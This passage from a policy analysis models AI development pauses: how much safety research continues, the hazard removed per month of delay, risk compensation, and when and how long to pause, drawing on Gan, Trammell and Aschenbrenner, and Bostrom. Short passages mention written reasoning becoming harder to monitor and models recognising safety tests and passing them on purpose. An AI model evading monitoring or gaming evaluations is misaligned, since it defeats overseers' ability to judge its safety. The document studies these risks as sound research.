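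The experiments also show why it matters whether a pause allows training. The translation tool requires researchers to train two copies of the model they are studying, and the auditing exercise requires a misaligned model to audit. Both could continue under a ban on record-sized training runs but would have to stop under a ban on all training.

### Diminishing returns to safety compute

A lab that pauses can move chips from capability research to safety, but twenty times as many chips will not produce twenty times as much safety research. Gan describes the returns with this function:

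y(s) = ψ + (1 − ψ) × (s/s₀)^α

Here s is the share of compute that goes to safety, s₀ is its usual value of 5 per cent, and y is the speed of safety research compared with normal. ψ is the fraction of normal progress that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a lab learns by studying the models it already serves to customers. α determines how quickly the returns to dedicated compute diminish. Gan sets both ψ and α to one half, which gives y = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05).

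| Use of compute | Safety share | Speed of safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Pause with all compute serving customers | 0% | 0.5 |
| Normal development | 5% | 1 |
| Safety share doubled | 10% | 1.21 |
| The AI Futures Project's slowdown | 25% | 1.62 |
| Pause with research compute moved to safety | 55% | 2.16 |
| All compute moved to safety | 100% | 2.74 |

Doubling the share of compute used for safety speeds up safety research by only about a fifth. One more percentage point of compute adds about 5 per cent of the normal speed when the share is 5 per cent, but only 1.5 per cent when it is 55 per cent. Once a lab has moved its capability compute to safety, moving the customers' compute as well raises the speed only from 2.16 to 2.74 times normal.

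*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives some real figures for comparison. In one week of 2026, safety took about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research compute. In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20 per cent of the compute it had secured so far on aligning superintelligence, over four years. On Gan's function, a lab with a 20 per cent safety share would do safety research at 1.5 times the normal speed.

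The two parameters are assumptions, and the results are sensitive to them. If only a fifth of normal safety progress needed no dedicated compute, moving research compute to safety would speed up safety research to 2.85 times its normal rate, while using all compute to serve customers would slow it to 0.2 times. If four fifths needed no dedicated compute, the rates would be 1.46 and 0.8 times normal. A customers-only pause therefore looks much worse if safety research depends on experiments than if it depends on watching models in use.

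The function also depends on safety's share of compute, not on the total. So in Gan's scenario, where compute quadruples in a year, a lab that keeps its safety share at 5 per cent does safety research no faster. This is doubtful if AI does much of the work, since more chips then mean more researchers. Suppose instead that the part of safety research that uses compute grows with the square root of the amount. By the end of a one-year pause, moving research compute to safety would make safety research about 2.5 times as fast as under normal development at that date, while a customers-only pause would make it about a third as fast. Automation therefore makes it more important how labs use their compute during a pause.

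### Findings that lose value on stronger models

Safety research on one model may not protect people from a stronger one. Developers now catch some misconduct by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Lindsey expects this to become less reliable as models do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

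Other findings last longer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same method to build their translation tool for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though they had to train a separate version for each model. General methods probably stay useful longer than facts about a single model or techniques that rely on a behavior that later models may not share, such as writing out their reasoning.

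Gan represents the loss with a constant rate, d. When capability rises by ΔF, the fraction of earlier knowledge that keeps its value is

e^(−d × ΔF)

Capability runs from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period, so a d of 0.69 means that half of what researchers knew at the start is still useful at the end. About 84 per cent would still be useful at a capability of 0.25, and 71 per cent at 0.5. Assuming a steady decline simplifies the calculation, but real losses could come suddenly.

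These losses matter most when a lab does its extra safety research first and then follows its usual development schedule. If knowledge keeps its full value, Gan's lab can stay under the hazard cap even if safety research is somewhat less productive than the scenario assumes, but if half the value is lost, the research has to be more productive than assumed. The loss of value over time can also be a reason to pause later.

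Labs could measure this loss by applying the safety methods they relied on a year ago to their newest model and recording which ones still work. A few such comparisons would help estimate d better than any general argument about whether alignment transfers.

### Allowing safety research and policing it

Many proposals focus on stopping AI development. Carlsmith argues that a good system of restraint must also let safety research continue and approve further development once it is safe enough. If AI is to do much of the research, the rules must give researchers access to sufficiently capable models and enough compute to run them.

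These permissions are hard to police. According to Gan, inspectors of a customers-only pause would need to confirm that no compute trains or improves models. For a pause that moves research compute to safety, they would need to confirm that dedicated capability research had stopped and that the safety compute was being used for safety research. Cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research because the two overlap. The customers-only pause is thus the easiest to police, but it allows about a quarter as much safety research as a pause that moves research compute to safety.

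Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcement within one country. Governments already forbid some research, such as work on chemical and biological weapons, and a serious legal ban deters most people. Enforcement between rival countries is much harder, because work on algorithms is much easier to hide than large training runs. Ruling out every secret project would take surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself.

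Seeking approval to resume development could also expose developers' secrets. A national regulator can examine a company's secrets without passing them to competitors, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building any. An international body would have staff from rival countries, so each government would expect its secrets to leak. Leaked algorithms could speed up illicit projects and shorten how long a pause can last. Sharing safety findings can also give away secrets, but Carlsmith thinks this is more manageable. Developers would not need to share all their safety research if each had to pass an outside check before building stronger models.

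Regulators could avoid some of these problems by prohibiting anything that might be dangerous, including alignment research on advanced models. Belrose expected research to slow substantially even under a milder rule, in which governments approve each safety project after considering its effect on capability. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think alignment is beyond present human ability, so they would use a pause to make people more intelligent and leave alignment to those people. Carlsmith expects enhancing human intelligence this way to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains. Under such a plan, a pause of one or two years would add almost nothing to the safety stock.

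### Setting low, middle and high estimates

The fraction of normal safety research that continues during a pause, p/s, is roughly the product of three numbers:

p/s = L × A × K

- L is the learning multiplier for the people and chips working on safety.
- A is how much researchers accomplish with the models they may study, use and train, compared with what they would accomplish if development continued.
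- K is the fraction of the findings that still holds at the later capability level of interest.

In the American example, half the capability researchers move to safety. In the low estimate none of their compute moves with them, in the middle estimate half of it does, and in the high estimate all of it does, which raises the safety share of compute from 5 per cent to 30. For A, the low estimate assumes that Belrose is largely right and researchers accomplish half as much without newer models. The middle estimate uses the 88 per cent from Gan's variant with threefold growth in productivity, and the high estimate assumes that researchers learn as much from current models as they would from newer ones. For K, the low estimate keeps half of the findings, the middle estimate keeps 71 per cent, and the high estimate keeps all of them. The 71 per cent comes from Gan's formula for a point halfway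 through the takeoff period.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of compute | 5% | 17.5% | 30% |
| L | 1 | 1.44 | 1.72 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1 |
| K | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| **Safety research that continues, p/s** | **25%** | **90%** | **172%** |
| Gain if developers can use stored-up chips at once | −5.8 months | 2.0 months | 11.9 months |
| Gain if restart rules prevent this | 0.7 months | 8.5 months | 18.4 months |

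The gains, in months of normal safety research, come from subtracting 73 or 19 per cent from p/s. They slightly understate the pause's benefit because they count all the research it displaces, although some of that would have faded.

With strict restart rules, this pause helps on all three estimates, although the benefit is close to zero on the low one. Without such rules, the pause loses almost six months of safety research on the low estimate. If the transferred staff secretly continued capability work, even strict restart rules would not be enough, because software would contribute about 32 points of normal capability growth instead of 19, which is more than the 25 per cent of safety research that continues in the low case.

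By the same method, the amount of safety research a pause allows depends heavily on where the compute goes. If a pause stops capability research completely while chips keep accumulating, and developers can use those chips at the restart, h/g is 54 per cent. With the middle values of A and K, a customers-only pause then keeps safety research at 31 per cent of its normal level, and developers lose nearly three months of it. Moving research compute to safety instead raises it to 135 per cent of normal, and they gain almost ten months.

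The right estimate depends on what the pause has to achieve. Someone comparing proposals can use the middle estimate. A regulator that promises to keep risk below a limit needs the low estimate, because the promise must hold even if safety research goes badly. In Gan's scenario, if a regulator can't rule out productivity below 57 per cent of the assumed value, no rule it chooses can guarantee both the hazard cap and a delay of at most 12 months.

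A pause of several years needs a separate estimate for each year. Carlsmith expects the first few years to be the most valuable for alignment research, because researchers will do the easiest work first. If the middle estimate of 90 per cent fell by a third in the second year, safety research would continue at 60 per cent of its normal pace. That is well above 19 per cent but below 73 per cent, so without restart rules the second year would undo most of the first year's gain.

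## Putting a value on each month of delay

The middle estimate is that a one-year American ban with strict restart rules gives developers an extra 8.5 months of safety research. Whether that is worth a year of waiting depends on how much danger the research removes and how much builds up in the meantime. The restart margin gives only a pass or a fail, so comparing the two requires the probabilities in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

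### From safety research to a probability

In Gan's model, the hazard in any month is

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed) × e^(−S)

The terms in brackets are the raw danger, before any safety research. The safety stock S multiplies both hazards by e^(−S), so one unit of stock cuts them to 37 per cent of their raw level.

At the end of a full-speed takeoff period, for example, state hazard and step hazard are each 2.82 a month, for a total of 5.64. The lab's 1.55 units of stock reduce that to 1.20 a month. If that rate lasted a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be 70 per cent. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

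With a cap on state hazard, the formula gives the logarithmic requirement curve described earlier:

R(C) = ln(unprotected hazard at C / tolerated hazard)

The requirement is zero wherever the unprotected hazard is already below the limit. With Gan's limit of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, the formulas give these values:

| Capability | Unprotected state hazard, per month | Required stock | Stock at full speed | Margin |
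|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.195 | 1.38 | 1.30 | −0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 2.78 | 1.46 | −1.32 |
| 1 | 2.82 | 4.05 | 1.55 | −2.50 |

The curve stays at zero until capability reaches almost 0.3 and then climbs in nearly a straight line. The lab falls behind mainly because it crosses the upper half of the range in about three months, which leaves almost no time for research. Step hazard makes the shortfall worse because it doubles the total hazard at full speed, so staying under the limit takes another 0.69 units. A lab can avoid part of that by moving more slowly.

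Accepting only a tenth as much hazard raises the curve by 2.3 units wherever the requirement is already positive. Cotton-Barratt's contours are therefore evenly spaced lines in this model, and a disagreement about tolerable risk corresponds to a fixed amount of extra research.

### What one more month is worth

Suppose a lab pauses for a month and then follows exactly the path it would have followed anyway, one month late. During the pause the existing model stays in use, which adds a month of its state hazard, w. Research meanwhile adds m units to the safety stock and so removes a fraction of roughly m from every later hazard. If A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, the research saves about m × A. The value of the month is the difference:

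value of a month = mA − w

At the start of Gan's takeoff period, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235, so the first month is worth

0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235 ≈ 0.117

An H of 1.386 means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a one-month pause lowers it to about 72 per cent. Waiting adds very little risk here because the first model is not very dangerous. Later in the takeoff period, w is much larger and A is smaller, so the value of a month's delay falls and eventually turns negative.

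Each further month of a pause removes less hazard than the one before, because less remains. A 12-month pause therefore removes 0.875, about 7.5 times the initial monthly rate, which lowers H to 0.511 and the chance of catastrophe to 40 per cent. Yet each month lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost the same number of percentage points. The first month takes it from 75 to 72 per cent and the twelfth from about 42.5 to 40, because the same reduction in hazard lowers the chance more when survival is already likely.

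This calculation assumes that compute does not grow during the pause, so the lab has no extra chips when it resumes. It also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the danger continued afterwards, the research would keep protecting people, and each month of delay would be worth more.

The 75 and 40 per cent figures are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not findings. The 40 per cent figure is for a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treated that system as equivalent to a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research, m, to match, so that each month of pause removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Someone who doubts that research works so well would use a lower m. If the full-speed risk stays at 75 per cent, the same pause leaves a 57 per cent chance of catastrophe at half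 the productivity and 67 per cent at a quarter.

The conclusion that delay is worthwhile at the start is much more robust than the estimate of how much it is worth. At that point, mA exceeds w as long as research is at least one fiftieth as productive as Gan assumes. An early pause therefore looks worthwhile in this model even if safety research is nearly useless, provided that the first AI model in the takeoff period is as safe as Gan supposes.

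The same formula applies to the estimates of p/s for the American ban. Multiplying 0.086 by 25, 90 and 172 per cent values the first month at 0.027, 0.105 or 0.203 of cumulative hazard. These values apply if restart rules keep developers on their old path and the share of findings that survives is the same at every later level.

### Lower starting risks and the cost of waiting

Many people think 75 per cent is far too high. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI at 25 per cent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. These cover different events and longer periods than Gan's takeoff, so they are only rough substitutes. Gan reran the scenario at 25, 10 and 5 per cent, assuming each time that the 12-month pause removes the same proportion of the hazard. On that assumption, the formula gives:

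| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Chance after the 12-month pause | Value of the first month, in cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 0.117 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.024 |
| 10% | 3.8% | 0.0089 |
| 5% | 1.9% | 0.0043 |

A lower starting risk makes a month of delay less valuable but never makes it harmful, because the danger of waiting shrinks along with the safety gained. But the loss from postponing AI's benefits then matters more.

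Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers a way to compare the two. In that paper, labs lose 0.25 per cent of the value of finishing for each month they wait. Labs deciding together would therefore wait another month if doing so removed more than 0.0025 of cumulative hazard. Every row of the table meets this condition, and the first month is worthwhile unless the starting risk is below about 3 per cent. The comparison treats a catastrophe only as the loss of the labs' future payoff. Counting the people who would die lowers the threshold, and counting people whom earlier AI might have cured raises it.

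A lab deciding alone uses a stricter test. If one of three similar labs slows down, it removes only its own third of the danger but bears all the losses from its delay, so a month of delay must be worth at least 0.0075 for it to pause. At a 5 per cent starting risk, all three labs would benefit from pausing together, but none would pause alone.

Labs competing for the lead require a much larger safety benefit before they will delay. In Gan's example, racing labs turn down delay that would remove 0.083 of cumulative hazard a month, about eleven times what the stricter test requires. The difference comes from the contest for commercial leadership. Three racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months, while a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would extend it to 69 months. Gan set the strength of the contest so that labs would race at the assumed speed, so the model can't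 show how strong competition really is. It does show that companies may keep racing even when a month of delay is worth a great deal to all of them.

Delay also affects customers. Gan estimates that if a lab spends a year only on safety research and then follows its usual schedule a year late, customers lose about 5 per cent of the value of its services over five years, but about half over two years. The five-year figure is small because services are worth much more after the takeoff period. Gan does not convert lost services into risk, so anyone using these numbers has to decide how much lost service to accept for a given reduction in risk.

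### When safety research achieves nothing

Setting m to zero isolates the effect of time. With no research benefit, a month's pause is worth −w, which seems to mean that any delay is harmful. That is correct for a slowdown. If a rule limits capability research to 7.7 per cent of compute instead of 50, the lab takes 30 months instead of 18 to finish and spends longer at every level. With the full-speed risk held at 75 per cent, Gan finds that this slowdown raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

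A 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.72 points, even though research still achieves nothing. The chips that build up during the year let the lab move through the dangerous levels faster once it resumes.

| | Length of the takeoff period | Time in the upper half of the capability range | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 months | 2.9 months | none |
| Slowdown throughout | 30 months | 3.8 months | +5.4 points |
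| 12-month pause at the start | 23 months | 2.1 months | −4.7 points |

The pause adds 12 months at a hazard of 0.00235 per month, for a total of 0.028. Faster progress afterwards removes 0.201 from the total hazard. The slowdown and the pause both make some systems arrive a year late, but in the pause that year passes at the safest level. Without compute growth, progress would be no faster after the pause, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 to 75.7 per cent.

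This benefit depends on state hazard rising steeply with capability. If every model were equally dangerous to run, the pause would raise the risk, because the takeoff period would still end five months late. A pause that begins late also raises the risk. If the takeoff period lasted 36 months at full speed, the benefit of an early pause would drop to 2.3 points.

If research is useless, other rules can do more harm than the slowdown. One proposal would make companies use older models for AI research. In Gan's version, where the research models are 21 months old, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points because most of the extra time falls near the end. A cap on monthly hazard can backfire even when research is weak but not useless. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the cap delays the lab by 52 months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage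 points, because the monthly hazard is lower but lasts for so many more months that the total risk rises.

Catching up quickly after a pause helps only when safety research works poorly. If safety research works as well as Gan assumes and the lab moves its research compute to safety, a one-year pause leaves a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe when the lab returns to its old schedule a year late. The chance is about 20 per cent if the lab instead uses its extra chips to catch up, even though that pause begins six weeks later. In this case, catching up shortens the exposure, but the lost time for safety research matters more.

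### When speed itself adds danger

In Gan's model, the step hazard of reaching the next level doesn't depend on how fast a lab gets there. This may understate the hazard for a lab that is catching up, since it has less time to notice faults and several untested changes may interact.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) allows for this by making hazard per month proportional to speed raised to a power ζ. The total hazard of crossing a given range of technology is then proportional to speed^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed does not affect the total hazard, as in Gan's model. Doubling the speed doubles the total hazard if ζ is 2 and reduces it by 29 per cent if ζ is one half.

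In Gan's example with useless safety research, the pause's benefit depends on the assumption about ζ. The benefit disappears once ζ reaches about 1.6, where doubling the speed roughly triples the hazard per month. If ζ is 2, the early pause raises the chance of catastrophe by about 2.7 percentage points. The slowdown now does less harm, raising it by 1.6 points, because its lower speed reduces step hazard.

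Nobody has measured ζ for AI development. Someone who thinks it is well above 1 should put more weight on the overhang argument and on rules that limit speed after a pause. With those rules, the benefit of shorter exposure is lost, but there is no need to know ζ.

### The argument for faster growth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner doubt that slowing technology makes civilisation safer in the long run. If the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is, then stopping at a level where that chance is above zero makes catastrophe certain given enough time. Survival is possible only if later technology brings the danger down towards zero, and in that case faster growth shortens the dangerous period. In their example, a world sent back to 1924 might be safer at first, but it would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

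They also expect people to spend more on safety as they grow richer, because they will value extra consumption less and survival more. The yearly danger could therefore rise and then fall even if every new technology were risky in itself. In their simulation, the danger today is about 0.1 per cent a year and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

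If the danger comes from developing new technology rather than having it, their result is less clear. Stopping permanently is then safest, because nobody runs the later experiments. If development will continue, the effect of speed depends on ζ, and good policy makes faster growth more likely to help because it prompts more spending on protection. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. In a passage from that version in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they add that the safest rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, but that this rate stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk.

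This argument is strong against a permanent stop but much weaker against a one-year pause. Even if the safest growth rate is above zero, it may be lower than the current rate, and a world that pauses AI for a year and then resumes has not stopped growing. The argument also concerns technology as a whole, while vaccines and most other protective technology could still advance during a pause in frontier AI. Dangers that AI might help end belong in w, but a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds less than 0.0001 a month, about a thirtieth of the state hazard Gan assumes at the start.

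The growth model and Gan's model disagree mainly about where safety comes from. In the growth model, it comes from better technology and greater wealth, so reaching them sooner helps, whereas in Gan's model waiting helps because safety research accumulates each month even if capability doesn't advance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which protection improves with time regardless of technology, and there a large enough acceleration makes catastrophe certain when humanity could otherwise have survived. The case for pausing AI therefore depends on safety research being more like that example, and so on how much researchers can do with existing models.

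### When developers spend the safety gains

Valuing a month of delay this way assumes that developers will follow the same path after the pause however safe they feel. But better protection may lead them to build or release more dangerous systems than they otherwise would have. Economists call this risk compensation, and the usual example is people who drive less carefully in safer cars.

A small model shows that the response can be larger than the original safety gain. Let C be capability, measured by what it is worth to the developer, and let b be the value of life without the new AI. Suppose the chance of survival is e^(−C/S), so that in this model doubling the safety stock halves the cumulative hazard of a given system. A developer who cares about both survival and capability maximises

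(C + b) × e^(−C/S)

The best choice is C = S − b, as long as that is positive. Suppose b is 1. With a stock of 2, the developer builds a system at level 1 and has a 61 per cent chance of survival. Doubling the stock to 4 would raise that to 78 per cent if the developer stayed at level 1. But the larger stock makes it worthwhile for the developer to move to level 3, which lowers the chance of survival to 47 per cent.

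This outcome requires a developer who is holding back a great deal because of safety and has much to gain from going further. Where something else limits capability, such as the supply of chips or a legal limit, developers can't use safety gains to push capability further, so more safety research makes people safer. Labs already racing as fast as their compute allows have little room to respond, while labs that had agreed to slow down until their systems were safer would have much more. False confidence makes the problem worse, because developers may take extra risks while relying on protection that does not exist.

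The effect is easy to add to the value of a month. If developers give back a fraction c of the safety gain by taking more risk, the value becomes

(1 − c)mA − w

At the start of Gan's scenario, a month of delay is still worth 0.057 if developers give back half the gain, and its value stays positive until they give back 98 per cent. When c is above 1, as in the small model, research during the pause does harm, and the wait adds to that harm. Nobody has estimated c for AI companies, and a company's behaviour soon after a pause may not reveal it, because building a more ambitious system takes time.

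The rules after the pause largely determine how much of its safety benefit developers can undo. They can undo little under a limit on capability or speed, but a lot under a cap on monthly hazard, because the cap lets a lab speed up whenever better protection brings its hazard below it. If the lab speeds up until it reaches the cap again, extra safety research leaves the monthly hazard unchanged and reduces the total only by letting the lab finish sooner.

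## Choosing when to pause and for how long

A month of delay has a net benefit of mA − w, where mA is the hazard that the month's research removes and w is the hazard that builds up during the delay. Both terms change as development proceeds, so the same pause can help at one date and do harm at another.

### When a month is worth most

In Gan's scenario, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed. The formulas give these values for a one-month pause at different dates, if the lab keeps its usual safety share and then continues along the same path a month late:

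| Month | Hazard still ahead | Hazard of waiting a month | Value of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 15.9 | 0.93 | 0.08 | about 0 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of a pause falls slowly for a year because capability rises slowly, and then drops fast. A pause that starts in month 15.9 or later raises the risk. This turning point moves to month 16.7 if the lab puts its research compute into safety, and to month 14.8 if all compute is used to serve customers. If a regulator decides on a pause in month 15, when it would still reduce the risk, but takes two months to impose it, the pause would increase the risk.

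### Two reasons to start later

These figures assume that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its findings never lose value. If stronger models make the research more productive, a later pause produces more findings. If findings lose value as capability rises, those from a later pause have less time to do so. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause in which the lab moves research compute to safety, then follows its usual path a year late. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent in every row.

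| Research productivity by the end | Knowledge that lasts to the end | Best start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start | Best start if takeoff lasts 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% | Month 0 |
| Tripled | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% | Month 0 |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% | Month 21.3 |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% | Month 26.1 |

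In the first row, delaying the pause has no advantage, because research done at the start protects every later step and the first model is the safest one to have during a pause.

Tripling research productivity does not change the best date to start the pause, because an immediate pause already removes about 89 per cent of all later hazard. The same pause started in month 12, when research would be 38 per cent more productive, would remove about 95 per cent. But waiting would leave the lab without the extra protection for the first year, and the lab would then spend the pause with a model several times more dangerous than its first one.

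If half the knowledge fades but productivity stays the same, a short wait adds little risk because capability covers only about 3 per cent of its range in the first 2.1 months. The lab's findings also last slightly better. The improvement is 0.03 percentage points, which is too small to plan around.

When both changes apply, their effects multiply. At month 9.2 research is about 22 per cent more productive than at the start, and about 14 per cent more of each finding survives to any later level, so the pause yields 39 per cent more usable knowledge. The extra knowledge also matters more than in the second row, because an immediate pause would lose half its protection by the end, leaving much more hazard for better research to remove.

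In the 18-month scenario, starting the pause immediately is at most about 3 points worse than starting on the best date. In the 36-month scenario, it can be 6 points worse. Someone who doesn't know how fast findings fade therefore risks little by starting early, unless takeoff is likely to be slow.

### Bostrom's case for a late pause

A much larger rise in productivity could reverse this advice. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects such a rise when developers first have artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities or better across the board. Until then, in what he calls phase 1, researchers can study only weaker systems, and safety improves at a moderate rate. In phase 2, developers have AGI but have not yet deployed it at scale.

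He divides phase 2 into four parts. Phase 2a lasts weeks or months, and progress is very rapid because researchers can test the actual system, correct it and use it to help with the work. Phase 2b lasts about a year, and progress is still fast although the easiest problems have been solved. Phase 2c might last several years, with progress back at roughly the phase 1 rate. Phase 2d continues indefinitely, with very slow progress in basic research.

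The best plan is then often to reach AGI quickly and pause briefly before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his cases, developers would normally need five years to reach AGI, but if they could choose their speed, they would do best to launch 1.3 years from now. Hurrying through phase 1 lets them use the productive months of phase 2 without making people wait too long for the benefits.

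The burst of progress is an assumption, and nobody has measured one. Bostrom and Gan also disagree about how dangerous it is to wait with a powerful system. In Gan's scenario, the month-17 model carries a hazard of 0.183 a month. For a one-month pause at that point to be worthwhile, research during the pause would have to be 3.2 times as productive as at the start. For the pause to be worth as much as a one-month pause at the start, research would have to be 5.3 times as productive. In Bostrom's basic model, a system that nobody has deployed adds no danger, so the only risk in waiting is the ordinary risk of dying. In a version where near-AGI systems double everyone's death rate, he finds that the best pause is modestly shorter.

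A lab that used its new system only for tightly controlled safety work would be closer to Bostrom's assumption, while one that kept running it across the company to write code and build its successor would be closer to Gan's. The case for a late pause is therefore much stronger if the pause also restricts how the lab uses the new system internally.

### When to stop waiting

Damon Binder proposed a simple rule in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, the best launch date comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, meaning the yearly risk from everything else. Suppose a launch would fail with probability p, and research shrinks p at a rate r per year. Another year of waiting then raises the chance of success by a fraction of about rp/(1 − p), but exposes people to a background risk of λ. The two are equal when

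p = λ / (λ + r)

It is better to wait if the current rate of progress is above this value and to launch if it is below. Because the rule uses only the current rate, following it can lead to launching too early when a burst of progress is still to come.

How long to wait depends heavily on which background risk one uses. Suppose the chance of failure starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. If λ is a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of human extinction from other causes, developers should wait 29 years, until the risk is about 1 per cent. A government that fears a nuclear war might use 1 per cent a year, and would launch after 8 years at a risk of 9 per cent. The essay *how do ai timelines affect existential risk* similarly argues that delay tends to lower the total risk of extinction if AI is dangerous compared with other threats, and to raise it otherwise.

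Bostrom bases the yearly risk of death on the average living person, who has about 40 years left and so a 2.5 per cent risk. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old and life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, developers in the same example should launch after only eight months, with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

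His formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | None | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | None | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | None | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

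Waits are longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, each year of waiting removes less danger than ordinary death adds, so waiting is pointless. If it improves very quickly, researchers finish most of the work soon, so a short wait is enough. Even at moderate rates, a long wait makes sense only if the starting risk is high.

The same rule explains why the four parts of phase 2 lead to short pauses. In an invented example, risk falls at a rate of 90 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, 50 per cent a year for the next year, and 10 per cent a year after that. Any starting risk between 14 and 74 per cent then gives the same pause of 1.3 years, because developers wait while progress is fast and launch when it slows down. If progress does come in a burst, knowing when the burst ends is more important for judging a pause than knowing how dangerous the system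 was at the beginning.

A fixed date also ignores what developers learn along the way. Bostrom considers a version in which they start with no idea which of seven values, from 1 to 99 per cent, the risk takes. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has dropped from 50 to 40 per cent. A pass lowers the estimate to 24 per cent and a failure raises it to 64. The best plan is to launch early after repeated passes and to keep working after failures. The plan loses its value if a dangerous system can recognise the tests and pass them on purpose, which is already a concern with current models.

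Gan's scenario has no burst, and learning doesn't slow down during the pause, so the best length is different. If findings keep their value, each month of research reduces the hazard of waiting and the hazard still ahead by the same proportion. So a pause that is worthwhile in its first month stays worthwhile, and developers should pause for as long as they can before a rival catches up. Even if findings lose value over time, total hazard is lowest with either no pause or the longest possible one. An intermediate length is best only if learning slows down, or capability builds up, as on the accelerating curve.

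### Whose lives the calculation counts

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive today. He leaves future generations for later work and says that his results do not by themselves support any policy. This restriction has a very large effect on the results. When he simply compares launching now with never launching, AI is worth building as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of living another 1,400 years is worth slightly more than the 40 years people can expect without it. If AI raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

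Critics in online discussion of the paper objected that people alive today also care about their children and humanity's survival. One suggested letting people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 5 per cent a year, this lengthens the wait from 8.8 years to almost 22 and cuts the risk at launch from 32 to 16 per cent. Even a modest concern for the future therefore removes much of the case for haste. Defenders of the approach replied that voters and governments usually put living people first.

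Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Under that reading, the model would also make it acceptable to kill 96 per cent of people with certainty so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, which suggests that average life expectancy leaves out something important. The model also excludes outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude, and assumes that everyone would receive the new medicine.

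Medical progress without superintelligence would also weaken the argument for haste. Bostrom agrees that it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would soon drop by 90 per cent. But he treats this as a special case, and critics complained that he never estimates how likely such progress is.

The best launch date varies even among living people, depending on how long they have left to live. With the same 50 per cent starting risk and 5 per cent yearly progress, an immediate launch is best for someone with 10 years left, while waiting about 15 years is best for someone with 60. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, who include many of the old and sick, favours an earlier date.

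The case for a one- or two-year pause depends less on all this than the case for a long one. For an average person, a year's delay adds a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the benefits arrive. Anyone who thinks a year of research would cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points should accept that added risk, even if they care only about people now alive.

### The shortest delay that can meet a safety limit

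A regulator may want to promise both that the hazard will never exceed a cap and that development will never fall more than a year behind, because a longer delay would let a rival catch up. Gan works out when the regulator can keep both promises.

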